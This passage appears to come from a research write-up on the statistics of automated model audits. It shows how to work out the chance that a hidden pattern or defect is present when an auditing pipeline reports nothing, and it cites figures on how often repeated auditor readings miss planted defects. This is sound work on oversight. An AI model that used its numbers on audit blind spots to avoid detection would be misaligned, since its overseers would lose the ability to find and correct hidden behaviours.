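When a pipeline reports nothing, the chance that a pattern is still there depends on the pipeline's recall and on how likely the pattern was beforehand. If there are no false alarms,

chance that it is present = prior × (1 − recall) / [prior × (1 − recall) + (1 − prior)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a pattern, a prior of 30%. A pipeline with a recall of 50% misses the pattern in 150 models and correctly reports nothing for the 700 models without it, so 150 of its 850 empty reports (18%) are wrong. With a recall of 90%, only 30 of 730 empty reports (4%) are wrong.

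Recall depends on how often a pattern occurs, so an empty report is good evidence only against fairly common patterns. For the typical pattern in the invented curve, an empty report lowers the chance that the pattern is present from 30% to 28% if the pattern, when present, would occur in 0.3% of outputs, to 14% at a rate of 3%, and to 1% at a rate of 30%.

Readers may disagree about the prior, especially for patterns nobody has thought of, so publishing the recall is more useful than publishing the final probability. Each reader can then multiply their own prior odds that the pattern is present by 1 − recall.

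A second empty report may add little evidence that the pattern is absent. With a recall of 50%, one empty report lowers the chance that the model has the pattern from 30% to 18%. A second, independent empty report would lower it to 10%, but if the second run would miss the pattern for the same reason as the first, the chance stays at 18%.

Even many independent runs can miss something that the pipeline occasionally finds. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that if each reading has a 5% chance of catching a defect, twenty readings will all miss it 36% of the time. In its tests, all twenty readings by three families of auditor missed 57 of 110 defective items. With six families and forty readings, 32 of those 57 were still missed, so the other 25 had been detectable.

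Some pipelines, such as the auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* under the direct-question prompt, rarely produce an empty report. For these, a reader can apply the same formula when one particular pattern is missing from the report. A chance hit rate of 5% barely changes the result.

A developer whose pipeline found nothing could then publish the number of outputs, the source of the prompts, and the pipeline's version and briefing. Using the invented curve, they would add that, in tests on 12 planted patterns, the pipeline found a typical pattern 50% of the time at a rate of 2% and 95% of the time at a rate of 19%. They would also give the margins of error, the results for the hardest pattern and the chance hit rate on clean controls.
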